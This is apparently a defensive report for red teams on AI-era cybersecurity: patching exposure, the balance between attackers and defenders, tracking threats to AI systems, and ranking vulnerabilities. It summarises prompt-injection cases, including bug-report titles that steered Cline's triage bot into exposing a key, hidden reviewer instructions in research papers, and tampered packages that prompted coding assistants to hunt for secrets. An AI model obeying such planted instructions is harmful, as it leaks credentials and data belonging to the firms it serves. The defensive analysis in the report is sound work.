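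| Days to install a patch | With the 2018 average | With the newest average |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Closed 3 days before the first attack | Open for 67 days |
| 30 | Closed 33 days before | Open for 37 days |
| 14 | Closed 49 days before | Open for 21 days |
| 1 | Closed 62 days before | Open for 8 days |

Faster patching removes most of the exposure but can't remove the remaining seven days, because no patch is available yet. During that week the firm depends on other measures, such as taking the program off the internet or detecting the intruder.

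The average does not show how long a firm is exposed to a particular flaw. If attackers first use one flaw 60 days before its patch and another 46 days after, the mean is minus seven days. A firm that takes 30 days to install patches is exposed to the first flaw for 90 days and to the second not at all. The average also counts only the first known attack on each flaw anywhere. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that at least two groups exploited before the patch and three more exploited afterwards. That flaw would have a negative value in the average, but a firm that patched promptly could still have kept out the three later groups.

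The trend also calls for caution. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* bases its figures on the company's own investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. Its average time to exploit therefore covers only the flaws that attackers chose to exploit, which are a minority. The average can fall below zero only if it includes attacks that came before the patch, so if Google left those out in 2018, some of the drop comes from a change in counting. The 2025 investigations also ended months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the newest models can't have caused the drop, though they could push the average lower.

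A firm can't install a patch until someone has written it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, though it had been searching for only about a month. By autumn, fixes were arriving at a record rate. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month.

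This may make things worse for a while for firms that patch slowly. Attackers can learn where to look from every fix, and a thousand fixes a month also give these firms more updates to test and install. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now asks organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a government survey in which only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

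### The cost of checking findings

Many software projects run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report flaws. AI made reports so easy to write that some of these programmes closed. CERT-EU says that cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026. In April HackerOne, the largest bounty platform, suspended new submissions to a programme covering open-source software. The reports to HackerOne, both real discoveries and poor ones, had overwhelmed the people checking them and the people writing the fixes. Better models will reduce the number of false reports, but each real flaw reported will still need a fix.

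Mozilla's early experiments, with models such as GPT-4, also produced too many false reports to be practical. Since then, the models have changed and Mozilla has begun to require a test case that reproduces each bug. For memory errors, a tool can detect exactly when a running program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues say they sent Mozilla 112 bugs checked this way, and all were real. Human contractors also gave exactly the same severity rating as Mythos Preview in 89% of 198 reports.

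No such tool exists for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they have no near-perfect check for them. The software that the firm in the example wrote around its assistant probably has more permission mistakes of this kind than memory errors.

Fixing takes people too. More than 100 contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and others built the search system, sorted reports and tested the fixes.

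*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that exploits suit automation well because they either work or they don't. A defensive change often has no clear sign of success, and it takes place on a live system, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage the defender wanted to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it. Attackers avoid most of this work.

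Chismon's argument is strongest for changes to live systems and applies much less to a red team that attacks a copy. If the team's agent gets a copy of the example assistant to send a contract to an outside address, the team knows that the attack worked and has broken nothing. Red teams can therefore automate their work almost as freely as attackers can, even where the people who make repairs can't.

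### Who has the best tools

Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview to defenders first, through Project Glasswing, which CERT-EU says has twelve launch partners and more than 40 other participating organisations. A head start like this lets a company such as Mozilla fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model.

The best closed models are only months ahead of open-weight models in cyber ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. According to KBY Technologies, the AI Security Institute estimates the gap at four to six months, and the NCSC expects open models to match the December results during 2027. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them, and CERT-EU notes that users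 can remove the model's safeguards with further training.

Closed models have safeguards that stop some attackers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests that tried to get around its rules, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% matters because a determined attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again. Refusals can also delay defenders, as Hugging Face found during its investigation.

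Defenders don't need special access to benefit, however. CERT-EU used publicly available models to build its own automated attack-testing system, which finds real flaws in working applications and drafts a patch for each one. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of AISI's own cloud platform, and they found and fixed several. A firm of ordinary size could try a similar exercise with its existing staff.

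### The positions on who gains

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects attackers to gain in the near term. AI can compress their work, such as searching for flaws and writing deceptive messages, into fewer steps. Monitoring, checking alerts and installing patches are harder to compress because they require care and coordination between several teams. The National Academies think AI could shift the balance towards defenders over the longer term, provided that investment and coordination continue. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, after a period that "may be tumultuous". They work for the company that sells the model, but they cite a precedent. Automated bug-finding tools helped attackers, as people had feared, but later became an essential part of defence.

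The optimistic view, that AI will help defenders more, depends on software eventually running out of flaws to find. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, says in The Next Web that the defects are finite and that defenders can finally find them all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarises a more general version of the argument, made by Garfinkel and Dafoe in 2019, that extra investment by both sides helps the attacker when investment is low but helps the defender once it is high.

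A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds each with probability *a*, and the defender independently finds and fixes each with probability *d*. The attacker can then expect to have this many usable flaws:

*U* = *N* × *a* × (1 − *d*)

If there are 100 flaws and both sides find 10% of them, the attacker has 9 usable flaws. If both find 50%, the attacker has 25. If both find 90%, the attacker has 9 again, and the number keeps falling towards zero as both sides find more. Better tools for everyone therefore make security worse before they make it better, which is roughly what the National Academies predict.

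In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, published in August 2025, Murphy and Stone object that many organisations never make the investment. These "trailing-edge organizations" run old software, have few security staff and patch slowly. They have been fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI removes that protection by making each additional attack cheaper. In the calculation, if a firm stays at 10% while attackers go from 10% to 90%, the number of usable flaws rises from 9 to 81. Even if the software's maker finds and fixes the flaws, the firm isn't protected until it installs the fixes.

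Murphy and Stone also doubt that the number of flaws stays fixed, since companies keep adding features, and even a security fix can introduce a new flaw. Mozilla fixed a very large number of bugs but says it hasn't found them all, so its results don't settle the question. It will be more useful to see whether equally thorough searches find fewer bugs next year.

CERT-EU emphasises how quickly defenders adopt AI tools. It attributes the large number of flaws now surfacing to decades in which software makers spent too little on security, and thinks that each fix permanently removes a way in for attackers. Its advice suits organisations that write software, but a firm that mostly buys software can adopt AI tools quickly and still have to wait for its suppliers to fix flaws.

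In October 2025, Schneier, Adkins and Evron described four phases in which AI-assisted defence might develop. Researchers get better tools, then companies make those tools part of their routine operations, then software makers find and repair flaws before release, and finally organisations patch other companies' software without waiting for the maker. They label all this speculation. Mozilla has since reached about the second phase and plans to check each code change as it comes in, which belongs to the third. The last phase looks much further off, partly because nobody has settled who is liable when a customer's own patch breaks the product.

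The latest official view comes from NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which accompanied the Zero Energy results. As KBY Technologies quotes it, the agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet its recognised security standards. It adds that defenders could probably detect such attacks, and that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It also says risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date.

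For most of 2026, the main weakness in the argument that AI was helping attackers more was that exploitation had not risen in step with the number of discovered flaws. Martin reported in both September and early November that experts had seen no such rise. The NCSC then reported a marked rise in attacks since September, so that objection is now much weaker. The evidence best fits Murphy and Stone's view that well-resourced software makers are gaining ground on attackers, while organisations that install fixes slowly are falling behind.

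### Does this carry over to AI systems?

Nearly all of this evidence is about flaws that someone can fix. The exposure calculation depends on the date the firm installs the patch, and prompt injection has no such date. The argument that flaws will run out doesn't apply to prompt injection either, because an attacker can always try another wording.

Even slow firms benefit immediately when a provider trains a model to resist injection better, because every customer who rents the current version gets the improvement without installing anything. A small accounts department then has the same model as a bank, with the same remaining weaknesses.

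Carlini and colleagues' distinction between tedium and hard barriers is useful for the parts around the model. A limit on whom the assistant can email is a hard barrier. The clerk's approval of payments is closer to tedium, because it works as long as it takes effort to produce convincing false invoices, and AI reduces that effort.

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more therefore varies between parts of the example assistant. The judgements in the table are based on the evidence above and the injection tests described earlier.

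| Surface | What AI changes | Who gains now |
|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself, from a maker that searches with AI | The maker can fix hundreds of flaws in a month | Probably defenders |
| Mail server that the firm patches monthly | Attackers can turn a published patch into an exploit faster | Attackers |
| Old internet-facing software that no longer gets fixes | Flaws are cheaper to find and stay open | Attackers, by a wide margin |
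| The firm's own code | Both sides can search, but people still have to check logic flaws | Whoever searches first |
| Cloud settings and access keys | Models can find mistakes, and the firm can search a copy of its own system | Defenders who look; otherwise attackers |
| Email and documents that the model reads | Automated attackers try many wordings; newer models resist more of them | Attackers who adapt to the model |
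| Fixed limits on what the assistant's tools may do | Little, if the limits have no flaw | Defenders |
| The clerk's approval of payments | False invoices are cheaper to write and more convincing | Probably attackers |

The row for the clerk has the least evidence, since none of the tests above measured how well people spot a false invoice. The firm can most easily change the result in the rows for its own code and cloud settings. It can read both, which an outsider usually can't, but that helps only if it checks them before someone steals a copy of the code or a key to the cloud account.

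## Who is attacking AI systems, and how can a red team keep track?

Most documented attacks on AI systems use stolen keys, tampered packages or unpatched software. Attackers also increasingly use AI against ordinary systems. Public evidence of serious harm from hidden instructions is still limited, partly because such attacks are hard to notice. A red team has to follow several kinds of sources because each covers some attacks well and almost completely omits others.

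### Catalogues of exploited flaws, and decoys

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue called Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, or KEV. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy exists, such as a patch. An entry is therefore good evidence that someone has used the flaw to attack real systems.

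Software for building AI systems now appears in KEV regularly. CISA has listed flaws in Langflow, a program for building AI agents, three times this year. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* covers the first listing, on 25 March, and VPN Central's *CISA adds exploited Langflow origin validation flaw to KEV catalog* (2026) covers the second, on 21 May. The third, in early August, was for a flaw that could let an attacker run code without logging in, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports September entries for LiteLLM, a gateway that connects programs to many different models, and for Kestra and Starlette, two general-purpose tools that AI systems often use. On 23 November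 CISA added a flaw in MONAI Label, which helps people label medical images.

KEV's entry conditions also exclude most prompt injection, which usually has no CVE number or patch. A red team therefore can't judge how common injection attacks are from their absence in KEV.

Entries can change after publication. 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*, which checks the catalogue every hour, recorded that on 23 November CISA changed the listed ransomware use of one 2024 flaw from "unknown" to "known". A team that reads each entry only once would miss such a change. The log also follows a catalogue each from the EU's cybersecurity agency and CIRCL in Luxembourg.

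Decoys can give earlier warning. A honeypot is a decoy system that its owner sets up to look vulnerable and then watches. The security company Sysdig caught attacks on the first of this year's Langflow flaws in its honeypots on 18 March, within 20 hours of its disclosure and a week before CISA listed it. But honeypots mostly attract attackers who scan the whole internet. An attacker who wants a particular firm's contracts has no reason to visit Sysdig's honeypots, so the firm needs its own decoys. It could leave a fake access key among the documents that the example assistant searches and raise an alarm whenever anyone tries the key.

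### Reports from companies, agencies and databases

AI companies can watch how people use their models, so their threat reports often describe an attacker's work in more detail than a victim could. But they can't see what an attacker does with an open-weight model on their own computer. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes Britain's NCSC as saying that attackers now combine hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Resellers sell access through accounts that may belong to someone else, which makes the user hard to identify. The companies' reports therefore have the weakest coverage of the attackers with the most reason to hide.

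National agencies draw on more kinds of evidence. In *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the NCSC says its assessments combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. Outsiders can't check the classified part, and agencies often leave out details a red team would want. They can also report late. The NCSC dated the start of this autumn's rise in attacks to September but didn't report it until late November.

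Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, depend heavily on press coverage and so over-represent incidents that are large, strange or embarrassing. MITRE's ATLAS case studies are more useful for mapping because they set out the steps of an attack. Some describe only demonstrations, so a team should check that a case was a real attack before counting it as threat activity.

### The autumn rise in attacks made with AI

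In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. In Anthropic's account of the November case, people chose the targets and approved the important steps, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* therefore goes too far when it says this kind of adversary no longer needs a human.

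By autumn 2026 much of this had become available as ready-made software. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that attackers were abusing ARTEX, an open-source tool for AI-run security testing, within weeks of its release in July. ARTEX was no longer available on the code-hosting site GitHub after 8 October, but it kept spreading. A count of ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet found 8,427 by late November, of which 7,596 had first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and red teams, so the count is a better measure of the tool's spread than of how many people attack with it.

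The NCSC said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin reports that it found none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The AI tools work fast, search exhaustively and cost little, but they are noisy and so, for now, easy to detect. ARTEX was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission.

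In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, the FBI says that AI-enabled campaigns have targeted organisations worldwide, including governments and police, since at least October. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order requires the term, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The FBI says these attacks quickly link several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control, trying newly found passwords and keys along the way. It doesn't name victims or say how many incidents there have been, but CISA says it has responded to "numerous" such attacks.

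Japan has better breach figures but worse evidence about AI. The monthly totals below come from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), the regulator's summary of breaches through unauthorised access.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
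| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

A fivefold jump in the daily rate is large, but the number of attacks may have grown less, because a firm and the contractor that handles its data may both report the same event. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on a single service provider in November that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If all of them reported it, that one attack would produce more reports than the whole table contains. However, Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so some attacks are missing.

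The regulator's summary doesn't mention AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, says many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers with AI tools, without saying who thinks so or why.

KEV has grown too. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November, compared with 224 in the same part of 2025. About four fifths of the increase came after July, when CISA added 152 flaws, compared with 72 a year earlier. The number marked as used in ransomware attacks stayed flat, at 28 compared with 29, but CISA sometimes adds that mark months or years later, so the 2026 figure may still rise. An increase in additions could also reflect a change in how CISA works, as KBY points out for a sudden slowdown.

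Together, these sources make a real rise in attacks very likely. They are much weaker evidence of how much of the rise AI caused, because neither Japan's reports nor KEV records what tools the attackers used. Estimates of AI's share rest on what the NCSC, the FBI and CISA saw in their own investigations. This uncertainty makes little practical difference to the example assistant's red team, because attackers are now more likely to find a forgotten access key or an open test server quickly, whether or not they use AI. Attackers' goals have changed less, and in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI will very probably make attackers faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change those goals. The part of a threat model that covers attackers' goals should therefore need less frequent revision.

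### Attacks on AI systems

**Stolen access to models** has been documented the longest. In May 2024 Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run models at the victim's expense. Microsoft later took legal action against a group it calls Storm-2139, which had collected customers' exposed keys and resold access to AI services. The NCSC's remark about illegal resellers suggests that the trade continues. A firm whose key is stolen may face a large bill, and the provider may suspend its account because of what the thief did.

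People also abuse accounts to copy models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material.

**Malicious models and packages** are well documented, though it is often unclear whether anyone was harmed. In early 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run harmful code on the computer that loaded them. Some may have been researchers' experiments. Altered software packages have done more damage. In August 2025 attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, that searched developers' machines for passwords and keys. They also ran any AI coding assistants they found and prompted them to help with the search.

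There has been at least one clear attack through a tool server. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that the developer of postmark-mcp, a tool server for sending email, had added a line that secretly copied every message to an outside address. The previous 15 versions had been clean, so a firm that checked one of them before connecting the server, and never checked again, would have missed the change.

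**Hidden instructions** have fewer confirmed victims. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers with concealed instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had put instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to make assistants remember the companies as trustworthy. These were real attempts to manipulate AI systems, but the people behind them sought only good reviews or recommendations.

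A more serious case occurred the same month, when someone used a stolen key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent. The researcher Adnan Khan had shown that text in the title of a bug report could steer the AI program that sorted Cline's reports and could eventually expose such a key. According to Khan, the attacker copied this method. The added code only installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines, but the attacker could have added much more harmful code.

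In its December notice, the FBI warns that attackers can hide instructions in emails and suppliers' invoices, which are almost exactly what the example assistant handles. The notice gives no case in which this happened. The FBI advises firms to prevent any system that reads outside material from starting payments, changing records or altering settings unless a person checks. The example assistant meets the advice on payments, but nobody checks its outgoing email, which the FBI's list omits.

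### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarises the company's account:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | An engineer clicks a malicious search advertisement and installs a tampered program. Binance notices, replaces the computer and changes the engineer's credentials |
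| September | A fake recruiter persuades a second engineer to download a test assignment containing malicious code |
| 20 October | The attacker uses an internal AI tool, through the second engineer's computer, to compromise the first engineer's machine and a third engineer's |
| 29 October | The attacker uses the first engineer's stolen credentials from the third engineer's computer, runs a program on Binance's systems and moves the money |

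People disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance hack. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes the exchange's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as saying that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the victim's AI tool, and that none of the other steps needed a model.

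Segal's reading fits the published account better. Fake recruiters, poisoned downloads and excessive permissions all worked before language models existed. The attackers may still have used AI to write the recruiter's messages or the malicious code, since Binance's account wouldn't necessarily show it. Both men also have a stake in how the theft is explained. Zhao's explanation makes it look harder to prevent, and Segal's company sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls.

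Segal also calls this the first large incident where the public record leads to the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools. The same question came up 14 months earlier with the Nx attack, although the stakes were far higher at Binance.

The account doesn't explain how the tool helped the attacker, which is what a red team would most like to know. The attacker may have used hidden instructions to manipulate a model, or the tool may simply have had access to other engineers' computers and carried out commands from whoever was logged in. Binance says it rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests the second explanation but doesn't prove it. Until more is known, the incident shouldn't count as a confirmed prompt injection.

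A red team can test for the second explanation now. The test belongs in the row for the clerk's requests on the example assistant's map, which includes requests from someone using the clerk's login. The team starts with control of the clerk's computer and asks the assistant, politely and openly, for things the clerk couldn't get alone. If the assistant can search the whole company's documents and the clerk can't, an attacker gains much more from stealing a junior employee's password.

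### How strong is the evidence for each surface?

The table summarises the public record of attacks, up to 6 December 2026, on the surfaces in the example assistant's map. It also includes a few surfaces that matter more to other firms. "Isolated" means a small number of known cases or attempts, even if they affected many people.

| Surface | Evidence | Most relevant cases, with dates |
|---|---|---|
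| Hidden instructions in email and other outside content | Isolated | Research papers, July 2025; Cline, February 2026 |
| False account number on an ordinary invoice, approved by a person | Repeated | An old fraud; the FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in losses from business email fraud in 2024 |
| Poisoned documents in a company's index | Research only | Experiments, 2024 to November 2026 |
| An assistant's memory | Isolated | Instructions behind "Summarize" buttons, February 2026 |
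| AI tool used through a compromised computer | Isolated | Nx, August 2025; Binance, October 2026 |
| Tool server | Isolated | postmark-mcp, September 2025 |
| System prompt | Isolated | xAI said that someone changed its Grok chatbot's prompt without permission, May 2025 |
| Hidden triggers in a model's training data | Research only | Experiments, 2024 and 2025 |
| Downloaded models that run harmful code | Isolated, with few known victims | Hugging Face uploads, early 2024 |
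| Code libraries | Repeated | Nx, August 2025; a self-spreading attack on JavaScript packages, September 2025 |
| AI frameworks and gateways | Repeated | Langflow, March, May and August 2026; LiteLLM, September 2026 |
| Servers that process outside files for AI | Isolated | The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 |
| Access keys and model accounts | Repeated | Stolen cloud credentials, May 2024; resellers, November 2026 |
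| Copying a model through its interface | Repeated | Anthropic's accusation, February 2026 |
| Mail systems and other internet-facing software | Repeated | N-able's MailAssure email filter in KEV, 23 November 2026 |

The dates matter because a label can become wrong overnight and some of the evidence is old. The evidence on malicious models, for example, is from nearly three years ago, so a team should look for something newer before spending a week on them.

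Several rows could belong in a higher category than the public record supports. "Research only" means that no clear public case has turned up, but attackers may still be doing it.

### When does a lack of reports mean something?

Suppose instructions in an email cause the example assistant to send a contract to a stranger. The mail server records that an account authorized to send email sent one. Nothing has crashed, and no malicious program is left behind. Unless the firm saved what the model had read just before it acted, an investigator would find it hard to tell an injection from a clerk's mistake. A stolen key used from another country leaves a much clearer trail.

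Security companies also distort the picture, because they report what their products can detect. Sysdig, for example, monitors cloud systems, so the attacks it finds are on cloud systems. Few companies sell a product that detects subtly altered payment drafts, so few publish figures on them.

Victims, and sometimes their employees, also have reasons to keep quiet. Segal points out that an engineer who suspects a job interview was fake can't report it without admitting to having used a company laptop to look for another job. Segal proposes that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone for such a report. Segal has no information that such reluctance delayed anything at Binance.

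Repeated coverage causes the opposite error, overcounting. The FBI's notice, Newsweek's story and ThreatRoundup's summary all appeared within two days, and a team that logged them separately would count one warning three times.

A simple calculation shows how much a lack of reports should count. Let *p* be the team's initial estimate of the chance that attackers are using a method against firms like its own. Let *q* be the chance that a public report would exist if they were. If the team searches properly and finds nothing, its estimate should fall to

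*p* × (1 − *q*) / (1 − *p* × *q*)

If *p* starts at 20%, the estimate after seeing no attacks depends on *q*. Honeypots would probably catch mass attacks on an internet-facing program, so *q* might be 90%, and the estimate falls to about 2%. For hidden instructions in email, *q* might be 10%, and the estimate falls only to about 18%. Both values of *q* are guesses, but even rough guesses keep a team from giving the absence of observed attacks the same weight in both cases.

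A lack of reported attacks on a surface should lower its priority when such attacks would be conspicuous and people have been watching for a reasonable time. The lack of reports deserves more weight if attackers have an easier way to reach the same goal. For example, few criminals would poison a model's training data to redirect a payment when a false invoice might work.

A lack of reported attacks should be given little weight when the attack takes little effort and is hard to see, or when the opportunity is new. Until recently, few firms had an assistant that read strangers' email and could also send messages, so past reports are a poor guide to next year. The firm can also raise *q* for its own system by recording what the model read before each tool call, then searching for messages that went to a new address soon after the assistant opened outside mail.

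### From a new report to a changed threat model

KEV gains about one entry a day, so a red team shouldn't try to read it by hand. KBY recommends exporting the catalogue and matching it against the products a firm uses, which a script can do every morning. Someone on the red team can read the agencies' and AI companies' reports once a week and check ATLAS after each monthly release. For each report that seems relevant, they find the original source and note whether it describes a demonstration, an attempt or an actual loss. They then find the affected part on the map and work out which arrow the report changes: who can start the attack, what it requires, or what it reaches.

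Take this year's first Langflow flaw. Suppose the developers of the example assistant had used Langflow to build a trial version, which still runs on a test machine that anyone can reach over the internet. The machine holds a copy of the live access key. In the threat model, email is the only way an outsider can reach the assistant.

Sysdig's report appears on 19 March. It describes attempts on decoys, which show that attackers are already looking for exposed copies of Langflow, but not that any company has lost data. The morning script finds nothing because CISA hasn't listed the flaw yet. The person who reads the report searches the firm's software inventory and finds the test machine.

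One assumption in the threat model is now false, because an outsider can attack the test machine directly, take the key and read company documents without sending an email or fooling a model. The team adds that path to the map, marks it "attempts seen, 19 March", and tells the developers the same day. The developers take the machine off the internet and install the fix. They also replace the key, because a copied key would still work after the fix, and check where the old one has been used.

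The red team then cancels two days of testing new wordings for hidden instructions and uses the time to test what an intruder on the test machine could reach. It also asks the owner of the third-party tool server whether that server runs Langflow, since the firm's inventory wouldn't include it.

CISA lists the flaw on 25 March. The team only changes the label to "exploited", because it finished the urgent work six days earlier. CISA lists two more Langflow flaws, one in May and one in August, which gives the team good reason to expect a fourth. The team changes the threat model to assume that an attacker can take over any copy of Langflow reachable from the internet, and it asks the developers to keep the program on a private network or stop using it. It also plans to review the entry in February, in case the developers have removed Langflow and the test is no longer worth the time.

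## How should vulnerabilities be ranked?

A red team with a good map of the attack surface and up-to-date threat reports still lists more weaknesses than it can test. Security teams have several tools for ranking ordinary software flaws, but these tools measure different things, and most are poorly suited to AI systems. For the example assistant, a rough estimate of expected loss works better.

### What the scoring tools measure

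**CVSS**, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. An analyst answers fixed questions about how an attacker reaches the flaw and what a successful attack does to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). Each answer has a set weight. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, give the formulas. In version 3, a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component has

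exploitability = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges needed × user involvement

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*))

and the score is the sum of the two, with a maximum of 10. Suppose anyone on the internet can easily exploit a flaw without logging in or waiting for a user to click, and the damage to all three properties is high. Exploitability comes to 3.9 and impact to 5.9, which gives 9.8. Nothing in this calculation depends on whether anyone is likely to attack.

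**EPSS**, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model calculates this probability daily from signals such as published exploit code, the age of the flaw and attacks that sensors have detected. The estimate covers attacks anywhere in the world, not those on a particular firm. Hellsten and colleagues found very low scores for equipment in power substations, because criminals can't easily make money from attacking it. Those scores offer little reassurance to a grid operator worried about a hostile state.

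**SSVC**, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, produces a decision instead of a number. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the decision tree that CISA uses. The tree assigns one of four labels (Track, Track*, Attend or Act) based on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the early steps of an attack, whether the attacker would gain partial or total control, and how much the organisation's work and the public's well-being would suffer. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible and telling the organisation's leaders.

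**AIVSS**, a scoring system for AI agents from OWASP, starts with a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. An assessor gives ten factors, including autonomy, tools, memory and unpredictability, a value of 0, 0.5 or 1 each. If *F* is their sum, then

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

*T* is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. *M* ranges from 1 for weak safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP sets *T* to 0.97 by default because attackers can use AI to turn a demonstration into a working attack so quickly that the difference between the two hardly matters.

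In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant. The flaw scores only 2.1 on CVSS, but the factors add up to 6.5, so the final score is 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 7.1. OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory in such cases, since patching the original flaw would change little.

OWASP's AIVSS score is not much use for ranking vulnerabilities. In OWASP's ten worked examples, the CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, with three rated Critical. The AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated Critical and three High. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores in the same band as equal, so the method reduces a fairly spread-out list to two tied groups. If a team gave the same factors and safeguards to every flaw in one agent, the formula would also leave the CVSS order unchanged.

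### How well do the scores predict attacks?

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested CVSS and EPSS as a busy security team would use them. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication and selected the top 5% by each measure. They then checked which flaws CISA added to KEV, its catalogue of exploited flaws, over the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Added to KEV later | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS | Missed by both |
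|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A random 5% of the 2025 flaws would have included about two of the 40, so both scores did better than chance, and EPSS did far better than CVSS. The 2026 result is too small to show which score is better. It also depends on luck, because thousands of flaws share a CVSS score of 9.8 and a team with a fixed budget has to choose among them. Martinuz and Ceravolo took the earliest published first, but a different choice could have put anywhere from one to five of the 11 on the CVSS list. In the 2025 group, their rule filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on that list, though no choice among the tied flaws would have put more than nine of the 40 on it.

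The study leaves out flaws that CISA had listed by day 30. In the 2025 group, CISA listed 92 flaws by then and 40 later. A firm that waits a month before ranking new flaws is therefore too late for most of the ones CISA lists, whichever score it uses.

Koscinski and colleagues are more critical of EPSS. They compared four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws and found weak agreement between them. Fewer than 20% of the flaws that attackers exploited had ever had an EPSS score above 50% beforehand. But 50% is a high threshold because exploitation is so rare. A flaw with a 10% chance of exploitation still belongs near the top of a list where most flaws have well under 1%.

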